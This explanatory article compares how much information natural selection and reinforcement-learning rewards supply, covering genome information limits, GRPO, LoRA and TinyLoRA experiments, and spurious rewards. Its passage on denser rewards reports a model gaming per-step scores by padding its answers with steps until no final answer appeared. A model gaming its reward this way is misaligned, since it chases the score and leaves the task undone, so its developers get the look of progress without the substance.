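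A breeder could use less selection in total by relaxing it as A becomes common, because drift is then unlikely to eliminate A. Hledík and colleagues calculated the best such schedule, which requires considerably less total selection than a constant strength does for the same chance of fixation. The total still cannot fall below the stored information divided by *N*.

*The cost of information acquisition by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2022) appeared as a preprint eight weeks before Hledík and colleagues' paper. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared selection with a statistical procedure for finding out which of two types is fitter. In one of its simulations, a population of 1,000 starts with equal numbers of both types, and one type reproduces at twice the rate of the other. Each birth or death provides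 a little evidence about which type is fitter, and how much it provides depends on the mix of the two types.

Selection moves the population away from the most informative mixtures as the fitter type spreads. The statistical procedure chooses the most informative mixture before every step, then updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. It could identify the fitter type several times faster than selection, although the confidence of its estimate fluctuated more. The comparison is somewhat unfair because selection also raises the population's average fitness, while the procedure only identifies the fitter type.

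### Keeping information despite mutation

Mutation gradually erases stored information, so a population needs continued selection just to keep what it has. How much it can maintain also depends on whether selection is strong or weak.

Suppose that selection is strong enough to remove every harmful mutation as soon as it appears. If each copy of a site mutates with probability μ, then *N*μ mutations arise at that site per generation. Removing one individual out of *N* costs about 1/(*N* ln 2) bits. Multiplying the two gives a cost of μ/ln 2 per generation for a site that stores one bit, so each bit of cost maintains

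$$\frac{\ln 2}{\mu}$$

bits. The population size has cancelled out.

Now suppose that the advantage is much smaller than 1/*N* and that mutation is rare. At most times, everyone in the population has the same allele at the site, so there is no variation and selection costs nothing. Over the long run, selection raises the average frequency of the favourable allele from 1/2 to about 1/2 + *Ns*/2. This stores (*Ns*)²/(2 ln 2) bits at an average cost of *N*μ*s*²/(2 ln 2), so each bit of cost maintains *N*/μ bits. When mutation is more common, the result becomes

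$$\frac{N}{\mu\,(1+4N\mu)}.$$

In a population of *N* = 10,000 with a mutation rate of μ = 10⁻⁸, each bit of cost maintains 69 million bits under strong selection and about 10¹² bits under weak selection.

Many sites under weak selection can together have a large effect on a trait, even if each site has little effect on the organism. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, free recombination and a mutation probability of 0.0005 per site. Each favourable allele raised fitness by 1%. In the long run, each site stored 0.088 bits, which means it had the favourable allele about two-thirds of the time. Individuals therefore had around 670 favourable alleles, whereas without selection they would have had 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 16.

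Maintaining a total of 88 bits across the 1,000 sites took 0.0012 bits per generation. At the strong-selection rate, the same 0.0012 bits per generation would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

This efficiency falls when selection on the whole genome becomes too strong. In simulations with 10,000 sites, a population with free recombination maintained about as much information as independent sites would, until the cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation. Beyond that, an allele's fate depended increasingly on which other alleles happened to share its genome. Very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection because it also removed useful variation at other sites. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost.

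### Long genomes that are mostly uncertain

Watkins had found a similar advantage for weak selection in 2008. In his example, Alice, an imprisoned fly breeder, breeds from the half of her flies closest to her target, and each site flips with probability *u* per generation. He asked how much information the flies can carry once mutation undoes her progress as fast as she makes it.

If the genome is short, Alice can keep every site correct. The chance that a genome of *L* sites has no new mutation is about *e*^(−*Lu*). As long as this exceeds one half, which holds for genomes of up to (ln 2)/*u* sites, she can breed from perfect copies alone. When *u* is 0.001, the limit is 693 sites. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster had reached the same limit when they studied how the first self-copying molecules could have survived. Longer sequences would accumulate errors faster than selection could remove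 them. They called this accumulation an error catastrophe.

Watkins showed that a sexual population can go far beyond this limit if it tolerates errors. Let *f* be the fraction of sites that match the target. Mutation lowers *f* by 2*u*(*f* − 1/2) per generation. Selection raises it by 0.80 standard deviations, or about 0.80√[*f*(1 − *f*)/*L*] in a large, well-mixed population. The two balance when

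$$f = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+2\pi L u^2}}.$$

A longer genome has a smaller fraction of correct sites but holds more information in total. With *u* = 0.001, a genome of a million sites settles with 69% of its sites correct and holds about 100,000 bits. The longest genome Alice can keep free of errors holds 693 bits. As the genome grows, the total approaches 0.115/*u*², which is 115,000 bits here. The weak-selection formula of Hledík and colleagues also scales as 1/μ² when *N*μ is large.

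Watkins's calculation assumes that each site in a child's genome comes from a random member of the whole breeding population. He ran simulations with populations of 500 in which each child had two parents, and found a somewhat lower capacity. The population has to be larger than about 1/(4*u*), where *u* is the mutation rate, to come near the theoretical limit. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that is about 25 million individuals.

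Without sex, the capacity is only of the order of (ln *N*)/*u*, even if Alice breeds every generation from the single best fly. For 500 flies and *u* = 0.001, this is around 6,000 bits. Adding more flies would help little, because the capacity grows only with the logarithm of their number. To match the sexual population, Alice would need a number of flies that grows exponentially with 1/*u*.

### The 25-megabyte genome

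These results explain what went wrong with Yudkowsky's limit on the human genome. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued that a mammal population gets about one bit of selection per generation. Copying introduces an error in about one DNA letter in 10⁸, and in a stable population selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise. Removing each mutation takes about one death, even if the mutation is only slightly harmful, because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills one. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect only about 10⁸ letters, the length at which each genome has one new error on average. At 2 bits per letter, that is 25 megabytes.

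This is close to the strong-selection limit of 69 million bits per bit of cost at the same mutation rate. But mammals reproduce sexually, and the simulations supported the one-bit argument only for asexual reproduction.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the error to the assumption that one death removes only one mutation. Suppose genomes carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 10. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average to 92, so the population can keep up with 8 new mutations per genome in each generation. Recombination then spreads the remaining mutations unevenly among the offspring, so the next round of selection can again remove many at once.

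Selection therefore removes a number of mutations proportional to the square root of the number present. A genome of *G* sites with mutation probability *m* gains about *mG* mutations per generation, and selection can remove on the order of √*G*. Gains and removals balance when *G* is on the order of 1/*m*², the inverse-square relationship that Wei Dai found.

Wei Dai tested mutation probabilities from 0.03 to 0.14 and extended the runs from 300 to 5,000 generations without much change in the results. He also tried a probability of 0.005 with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites. Selection should have maintained about 200 correct sites under Yudkowsky's rule, but the population kept about 947. Setting MacKay's formula for the gain from sexual reproduction, 0.62√[*f*(1 − *f*)*G*], equal to the loss from mutation, *mfG*, gives 939.

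Yudkowsky still found it hard to see how one bit of selection could have such a large effect. Wei Dai posed a similar puzzle about a true-or-false exam. Suppose Alice has to guess the answers to 100 questions, and Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If Bob tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, she can give that answer to every question, which raises her expected score from 50 to 54.

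The numbers are the same as in Maynard Smith's example with 100 sites. Alice gains four correct answers from one bit because she does not learn which of her answers are correct. Her answers therefore contain only about half a bit of information about the key, by Watkins's formula.

Wei Dai had also suspected that population size might matter. There are so many ways to remove half of *N* individuals that specifying one takes almost *N* bits, so he suggested a limit proportional to *N*. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might extract that much information from a deliberately chosen set of deaths, but not all of it would end up in the allele frequencies. Wei Dai later agreed that his argument was not really relevant. However, the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved 15 years later is also *N* bits per generation when *C* is 1 bit and *k* is 1. Yudkowsky's objection was reasonable too, since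 under strong selection a population can store far less information than this limit allows.

The human genome may still contain 25 megabytes of useful information or less, even though the 25-megabyte limit fails. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, and that dogs do not seem to be more complex than dinosaurs. For most species, *N*/μ is much larger than the genome, so the weak-selection formula sets no useful limit. But that formula assumes that sites have independent effects and recombine freely. In real genomes, neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together, and some sites are under strong selection, which makes their information much harder to maintain.

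Biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues expect even this part to contain less than 2 bits per letter, because different sequences can often do the same job. The rest could still contain substantial information spread thinly over many sites, each under selection too weak to detect. Watkins suggested that long stretches of apparently useless DNA might help control in this way how genes are switched on and how organisms develop. Development would then have to respond reliably to the combined effect of very many sites, most of them only slightly more likely than chance to be in the right state. Watkins did not know whether evolution tends to produce such arrangements, or whether they would remain stable if it did.

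## How much information an episode and an update carry

In reinforcement learning, as in evolution, information comes from many trials that each reveal very little. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most *H*(*p*) bits, the entropy of the outcome when the pass rate is *p*. This limit is 1 bit at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits at 0.01.

*H*(*p*) is an average over passes and failures, which can carry very different amounts of information. At a pass rate of 0.01, a pass carries log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, while a failure carries only 0.0145 bits, and the average is 0.08 bits. At 0.99 the amounts for passes and failures are swapped, so the average is the same. Toby Ord points out in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that this low average could make it slow to raise a competent model to the reliability of over 99% that many practical uses require.

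If a model never passes, the entropy is zero, and Thinking Machines note that the model then learns nothing. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) had earlier measured a task's difficulty by a related quantity, the mutual information between a policy's parameters and the total reward of an episode. This is also zero if every setting of the parameters earns the same reward.

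### Why a longer answer adds nothing

The limit is the same whether the model writes 10 tokens or 10,000. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot increase the information it contains about its source. For example, a summary of a witness statement cannot contain more evidence about a crime than the statement itself.

A model's answer depends on the question, the model's weights and the random numbers used in sampling. The random numbers are independent of the answer key, so an answer of any length contains no information about the key beyond what is already in the question and weights. Only the grade can add more. Long reasoning can still raise the pass rate, because the model may work out consequences of the information in the question and weights.

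Text from outside the model, by contrast, can give the model information to use immediately, in the same episode. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, and gets back the message "expected 56, got 54". If the model had considered 100 answers equally likely, that message provides 6.6 bits.

Not all the information in the tools' messages may reach the weights. Policy gradient methods make the model's own tokens more or less likely, so they do not directly train it to predict the messages it receives. But the update does depend on the messages, because they are part of the context in which the model chose its next tokens, so the one-bit limit does not strictly hold for episodes with tools. Thinking Machines add that methods that train a model to predict its observations could extract much more information from each episode, and that the limit may apply only to policy gradients.

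### What the reward contributes to an update

In its simplest form, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) writes out for language models, the policy gradient update from one episode is

$$g = (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x).$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the sampled answer, *r* the reward and *b* the baseline. The model's weights are θ, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ, has one component for each weight and points in the direction that makes *y* more likely.

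For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient has 8 billion components. An engineer with a copy of the model and its random numbers could compute all of them before anyone graded the answer. The grade is needed only for the multiplier *r* − *b*, known as the advantage, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. The reward therefore sets only the sign and size of the update, along a direction already fixed by the model's own sample.

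Thinking Machines turn this into a proof. Let *R* be the unknown rule that decides which answers pass, *S* the gradient, *A* the advantage and *G* = *SA* the update. Given the training history so far,

$$I(G;R) \le I(S,A;R) = I(A;R\,|\,S) \le H(A),$$

where *I* is mutual information. The first step is the data-processing inequality, since *G* is computed from *S* and *A*. The second holds because *S* is independent of *R*, and the third because a quantity cannot carry more information than its entropy. If the advantage can take *k* values, *H*(*A*) is at most log₂ *k*, which is one bit for pass or fail. The size of the model does not appear anywhere.

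*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises similar limits derived by Yingru Li. If a single advantage multiplies the gradient of the whole episode, the update carries at most log₂ *B* bits. If each step has its own advantage, the limit becomes the entropy of the rewards. Lu takes *B* to be the batch size, which implies that a batch of one carries no information, but a single verdict compared with a fixed baseline can carry a full bit. The formula makes sense if *B* is instead the number of values the advantage can take, as in the proof above. If the only reward is a verdict at the end, giving each step its own advantage does not raise the limit, because the entropy of the rewards is still at most one bit.

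The proof limits how much an update can reveal about the rule. A similar argument limits the stored information, which depends on how real training differs from training with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes such random-reward training, which changes only the reward, so that it no longer indicates whether an answer is correct. Suppose each random reward is a coin flip that comes up "pass" with probability *p*, the model's current pass rate on that question. In real training, a correct answer always passes, whereas the coin would pass it with probability *p*. Each pass therefore adds log₂(1/*p*) bits to the KL divergence between the two kinds of run, each failure adds log₂[1/(1 − *p*)], and the average per episode is *H*(*p*). By the same chain rule that Hledík and colleagues used for genomes, the information stored in the final weights cannot exceed the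 sum of *H*(*p*) over all episodes.

### Which part of the answer deserves the credit

A verdict on a 10,000-token answer does not show which tokens were responsible. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and similar methods, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. *RISE* (2026) points out that such an update cannot distinguish helpful reasoning steps from irrelevant or harmful ones.

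Averaging over many attempts can show which steps helped a model succeed. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) measures a model's progress through an answer by the bits "still owed", the negative base-2 logarithm of its current chance of success. Suppose a model raises its chance from 1/16 to 1/4 by choosing a good method. The choice reduces the bits owed from 4 to 2, so it produces 2 bits. Attempts with the good method pass four times as often as the average attempt, so over many attempts the updates favour it, even though no grader assessed the method. Irrelevant steps are as common in failures as in successes, so their updates roughly cancel out.

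These bits measure how much a step improves the odds. They do not add to the information in the verdict, but grading parts of an answer separately would. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of problems, that dividing episodes into more pass-or-fail segments speeds up learning.

### Batches and silent groups

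A batch of *B* episodes with pass rate *p* carries at most *B* × *H*(*p*) bits. For a batch of 512, the limit is 512 bits at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 41 bits at 0.01. If the questions differ in difficulty, the limit is the sum of the episodes' separate entropies, which can be far below the limit calculated from the average pass rate. If a model always passes half of the questions and always fails the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5 but the limit is zero.

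GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient. At a pass rate of 0.01, this happens to about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

Little information is lost this way, because 16 failures at that pass rate together carry only 0.23 bits. The 15% of groups with at least one pass supply about 85% of the total information. But the groups with no passes take as much computing time as the others.

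In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that 51.3% of groups of eight answers were silent, meaning that all eight passed or all eight failed. If every question had a pass rate of 0.5, only 0.8% of groups would be silent. Applying the entropy formula to the pass rates they report gives about 0.4 bits per episode.

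They then tried to move pass rates towards 0.5. They had the model continue from the opening part of one of its own successful answers on questions it mostly failed, and from the opening part of a failed one on questions it mostly passed. On a software-repair benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in 173 hours instead of 268. Part of the time saved came from reusing text that the model would otherwise have generated.

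The pass rate also seems to matter apart from the number of usable groups. Reusing a fixed half of each earlier answer left 85 usable groups per update, and training converged in 131 updates. Adjusting the length of the reused portion to keep the pass rate near 0.5 left only 80 usable groups per update, but training converged in 110 updates. The ordinary method took 211. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

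### What a rare success is worth

At a pass rate of 0.01, a model needs 100 attempts on average for one success. The 100 pass/fail results carry 8.1 bits, 6.6 from the success and 1.4 from the 99 failures. Keeping only successful outputs, as in truncation selection, shifts the distribution by log₂ 100, which is also 6.6 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per success | Bits in those attempts | Shift from keeping only successes |
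|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 10 | 4.7 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 100 | 8.1 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 10 bits |

When the pass rate is low, each attempt carries less information, but a success can justify a larger shift. At pass rates of 0.5 or below, the attempts needed on average for one success together carry between 1 and 1.44 bits more than that shift.

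Whether one success is enough to produce the whole shift depends on how much it reveals about the outputs that pass. If a model assigns equal probability to 100 answers and only one is right, a single success identifies it. But if the passing 1% of outputs are programs that use many unrelated approaches, one success shows only one of those approaches. A model that always copied that program would pass every time but lose the other approaches.

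### The comparison with supervised tokens

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict text that someone else has written. Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast collection of text, works this way. The less the model expected a token, the more information the token carries. If the model gave a token a probability of 1/8, that token carries 3 bits.

In an article for Thinking Machines, John Schulman estimates that supervised training data typically carries around 1 bit per token. At that rate, a supervised example of several thousand tokens carries thousands of bits, while a reinforcement-learning episode of the same length carries at most one. Schulman estimates that in the company's training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the model had to absorb at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3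 million episodes, could have received up to 5.3 million bits, about as much as 5.3 million tokens of ordinary text, or some fifty novels.

Ord compares how much information pre-training and reinforcement learning provide for the same amount of computing. A model's vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so a token carries at most about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord puts the figure for most of pre-training at about 3. For reinforcement learning, he assumes at least 10,000 tokens per episode for hard mathematics and guesses a million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. One bit per episode is then at most 0.0001 bits per token for mathematics and about 0.000001 for software. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training.

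These figures assume a pass rate near 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.01, an episode of 10,000 tokens carries 0.000008 bits per token, so pre-training at 3 bits per token provides about 370,000 times as much information per token, instead of 30,000 times.

Ord checks his estimate of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens. At roughly 30 bits of computer memory per parameter, the model has 3 bits of capacity per token. But memory is a poor measure of how much a network can learn. Thinking Machines cite experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the model could store only 0.2 bits per token, less than a tenth of the information Ord says it receives in pre-training.

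Much of that information would also be useless. A ten-digit phone number in an advertisement carries 33 bits, but learning it only helps the model predict other copies of the same number. Thinking Machines similarly note that their own figure, the model's total loss over its first pass through a dataset, is an upper limit on what it takes to memorise the data, and that memorising takes more capacity than learning the patterns that carry over to new text. The bits in a verdict, by contrast, are about success at the task.

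The extra information a supervised example gives about the answer also doesn't come from the length of its text. Suppose a model considers *k* answers equally likely and exactly one is right.

| Possible answers | Seeing the right answer | Seeing a verdict on one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 0.0003 bits |

When there are two possible answers, a failure identifies the right one just as a pass does, but when there are 100, a failure still leaves 99 possibilities. The last row roughly corresponds to an untrained model that has to learn the next word of a sentence from pass/fail verdicts alone, which is one reason developers pre-train language models before using reinforcement learning.

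Supervised training also needs someone to produce the right answer. If a person writes it, the model gets 6.6 bits from one example. If the developer instead samples answers from a model with a pass rate of 0.01 and checks them, finding a correct one takes 100 attempts on average, and the example's 6.6 bits come from verdicts that carry 8.1 bits in total. Supervised training on a model's own successes therefore has no advantage in information per attempt, but training on human text has an advantage because people have already found the answers.

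In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord instead measured how much a model improves for a given amount of computing, using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He found that using about 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning improves a model as much as using 100 times more when it answers questions. We would expect this if the reward supplied little information, but other causes could produce the same pattern, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that the data on scaling up reinforcement learning are thin.

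### Graded rewards and noisy graders

The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of ten, the 11 possible scores set a limit of about 3.5 bits. The score will usually carry less than that because the test results are related; for example, a program that does not run fails all ten.

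Partial credit helps most when full success is rare. Suppose 1% of attempts earn full marks, and the rest are equally likely to earn half marks or nothing. The entropy of the reward is then 1.07 bits, 13 times as much as when half marks count as failure. But nearly all the added information distinguishes half marks from nothing. That information helps the model reach full marks only if answers that earn half marks are a step towards better ones.

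Grading errors can raise the entropy of the reward while reducing the information it carries about whether an answer is correct. If the pass rate is 0.01 and the grader makes a random mistake one time in ten, it will report a pass 10.8% of the time, and only one in twelve of those passes will be correct answers. The entropy of the reward rises from 0.08 to 0.49 bits, but the reward now carries only 0.025 bits about whether the answer was correct.

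*ContextRL* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, argues that such errors are hard to avoid when the grader has only a reference answer to compare with. Even the best possible grader cannot then always tell whether a response is correct. Systematic errors, such as a faulty test that always accepts the same wrong program, don't reduce the amount of information in the verdict, but part of that information is about the fault rather than about whether the response is correct.

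### Repeated questions

Training runs usually give a model the same question many times. If the right answer is a whole number below 1,000, it contains at most 10 bits, so 32 attempts cannot reveal 32 bits about it. Schulman's 320,000 bits is a safe upper limit, but the verdicts may reveal much less about the answers.

Repeated guesses lower the figure further. If a model considers 100 answers equally likely, 100 attempts will include only about 63 different answers. The verdicts carry 4.7 bits about the key on average, whereas their entropies add up to 8.1 bits. If 16 attempts end in only three different answers, either one of the three is right or none is, so there are four possible sets of verdicts, which carry at most 2 bits.

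Training can keep improving a model after the verdicts have revealed everything about the answer key. Suppose a model gives the answers 56 and 54 a probability of 0.50 each, and 56 is correct. The first verdict reveals which is right, so anyone who remembers it can predict all the later ones. But one policy gradient update may raise the probability of 56 only to 0.51. The next verdict adds no information about the key, but the update based on it raises that probability a little more.

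The limit on stored information does count these later verdicts, because it compares training on real rewards with training on coin tosses. Real rewards always favour 56, while coin tosses favour 56 and 54 equally, so the two kinds of run diverge further with each repetition.

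## Experiments on how much reinforcement learning writes into a model

If a training run supplies only a few hundred thousand bits, a model should not need billions of adjustable weights to store what it learns. Researchers have tested this by freezing a model and training a small addition to it, usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

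$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where γ is a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. At rank *r*, *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the adapter for this matrix has 8,192*r* parameters. At rank 1, that is about 0.05% of the original.

### Rank 1 against full training

Thinking Machines compared training adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with training all the weights, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They searched for the best learning rate (the step size of each update) separately in every condition. Adapters needed a rate about ten times that of full training, so using the same rate for both would have made the comparison unfair.

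In the supervised experiments, the models made one pass through either a dataset of instructions and replies or part of a dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full training. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, generally sooner the lower their rank. They kept learning slowly but seemed to be running out of capacity.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training, to within the noise of the runs. They chose Llama because Qwen's developers had included data in pre-training to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on a harder set of problems gave almost identical learning curves for every rank and for full training.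 In both cases the model's answers grew longer as it began to check its work and backtrack.

The run on MATH supplied at most 320,000 bits, one for each episode. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it has room for 6 million bits, 19 times that maximum. The experiment is therefore an easy test of the one-bit limit, because the adapter would also have had enough room for ten bits per episode. It does suggest that the model did not have to store thousands of bits per episode, which would have totaled hundreds of millions.

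The position of an adapter also matters. In both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, Thinking Machines got worse results from adapting only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, than from adapting only the layers that process each token separately. In a supervised comparison, an adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the other layers. An adapter's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it had too little capacity.

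mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same match with full training in supervised and reinforcement learning on small datasets. The result is not limited to mathematics either. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full training when the reward came from human feedback.

### Thirteen parameters

An ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B needs at least about 3 million parameters, because every matrix needs at least one column in *B* and one row in *A*. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that allows adapters smaller than this.

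TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The method takes the two strongest patterns in *W* and lets training only remix them. A 2 × 2 matrix describes the remix, and this matrix is itself a weighted sum of fixed random matrices *P*ᵢ:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

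The directions and strengths in *U*, Σ and *V* stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers *v*ᵢ. Layers can share the same *v*ᵢ, so the update to a whole model can be as small as a single number.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems, making three passes with eight attempts per problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks.

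| Trained parameters | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from full training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so differences in method could affect the shares. Smaller models needed more trained parameters to reach a given share. In the 3-billion-parameter version, training 16 parameters gave 29% of the gain from full training, and training 252 gave 80%.

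Morris and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on GSM8K. With 13 trained parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

The paper gives two starting scores for the same model on GSM8K: 76% in its GSM8K comparison and 88.2% in its benchmark results. Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained 15 points if the model started at 76%, but about 3 if it started at 88.2%. Measured against the higher score, supervised training with so few parameters made the model worse.

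Morris and colleagues explain the difference by what each method requires a model to learn. A worked solution does not indicate which of its features matter, so a model trained to imitate it also has to learn the wording and layout. In reinforcement learning, irrelevant features average out over many attempts. But the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text, because the model generated the reinforcement-learning text itself and the supervised text came from elsewhere. They acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

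Llama models did much worse than Qwen models with tiny updates and generally needed about ten times as many parameters. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen already contains the necessary knowledge and that the update mainly changes its style, for example by making answers longer. Their experiments covered only mathematics.

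### Denser rewards

If the information in the reward determines how large an adapter must be, a more informative reward should need a higher rank. Gernitis tested this prediction in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a solo project for a Stanford course in 2026. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH with three kinds of reward: one verdict on the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each token. The token scores depended on how likely a larger model was to write the same token. He tried five ranks from 1 to 256, and full training, with three runs of each.

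| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55% | 55% |
| Each step, at its best point | 47% | 48% |
| Each token | 43% | 42% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Gernitis concludes that the need for capacity does not depend on how much information the reward carries, but his data are too weak to settle this. He tested on only 100 questions, which leaves an error of about 5 points, as large as the gain from the token scores. Each run also had only 1,600 episodes, so the final-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits, far too few to fill even a rank-1 adapter. The token scores could have supplied much more, but he did not measure how much.

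The step scores caused a different failure. They added up over an answer, so the model could raise its total score by writing more steps. It eventually filled the available space without giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to about zero at every rank. Extra bits about what scores well do not help if they are not about which answers are right.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide better evidence on how far an update can be compressed in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate rank-64 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in each of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then used on-policy distillation, training a TinyLoRA version of the model to match the rank-64 version's token probabilities on text that the TinyLoRA version generated. Finally,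 they rounded each trained parameter to one of five values, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per parameter. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the rank-64 versions.

They wanted updates this small in order to prove that the models would do well on new questions. An update of *C* bits is one of at most 2^*C* possible updates. If *C* is small compared with the number of training questions *m*, it is unlikely that any of these updates does well on all the training questions merely by luck. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind should therefore fall short of training accuracy by little more than

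$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

In three of the domains, *m* was between about 440,000 and 500,000, and this penalty came to 7–8 percentage points. These figures imply that the updates contained several thousand bits. Zhu, Alur and Kang could still guarantee an accuracy 9–51% above that of the original model.

Training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning gave training rewards about 10% lower. A tiny adapter can apparently hold a solution that reinforcement learning has trouble finding when it trains that adapter directly, so the smallest adapter that trains well may be larger than the solution requires. Like supervised training, distillation gives feedback on every token, yet its result fitted into several thousand bits. This suggests that supervised training did badly in the comparison by Morris and colleagues partly because the model had to imitate unfamiliar text, not only because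 the feedback was dense.

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) reports short experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The KL divergence between the trained and original models grew with the rank of the LoRA adapter. LoRA training preserved accuracy even without the usual penalty on this divergence. The shift in a model's outputs therefore depends partly on the form of the update, so it cannot by itself show how much information the reward supplied.

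### Rewards from coin tosses

The baseline for measuring stored information is a model trained on coin-toss rewards, which carry no information about correctness. In a plain policy gradient update, the effects of these random rewards average out to zero, so one might expect the model to drift without improving.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, instead found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

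Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.9. Updates that lower the probability stop having an effect once it reaches 0.72. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks updates that raise it. Random rewards can therefore reinforce what a model already tends to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which often led to correct answers.

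*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

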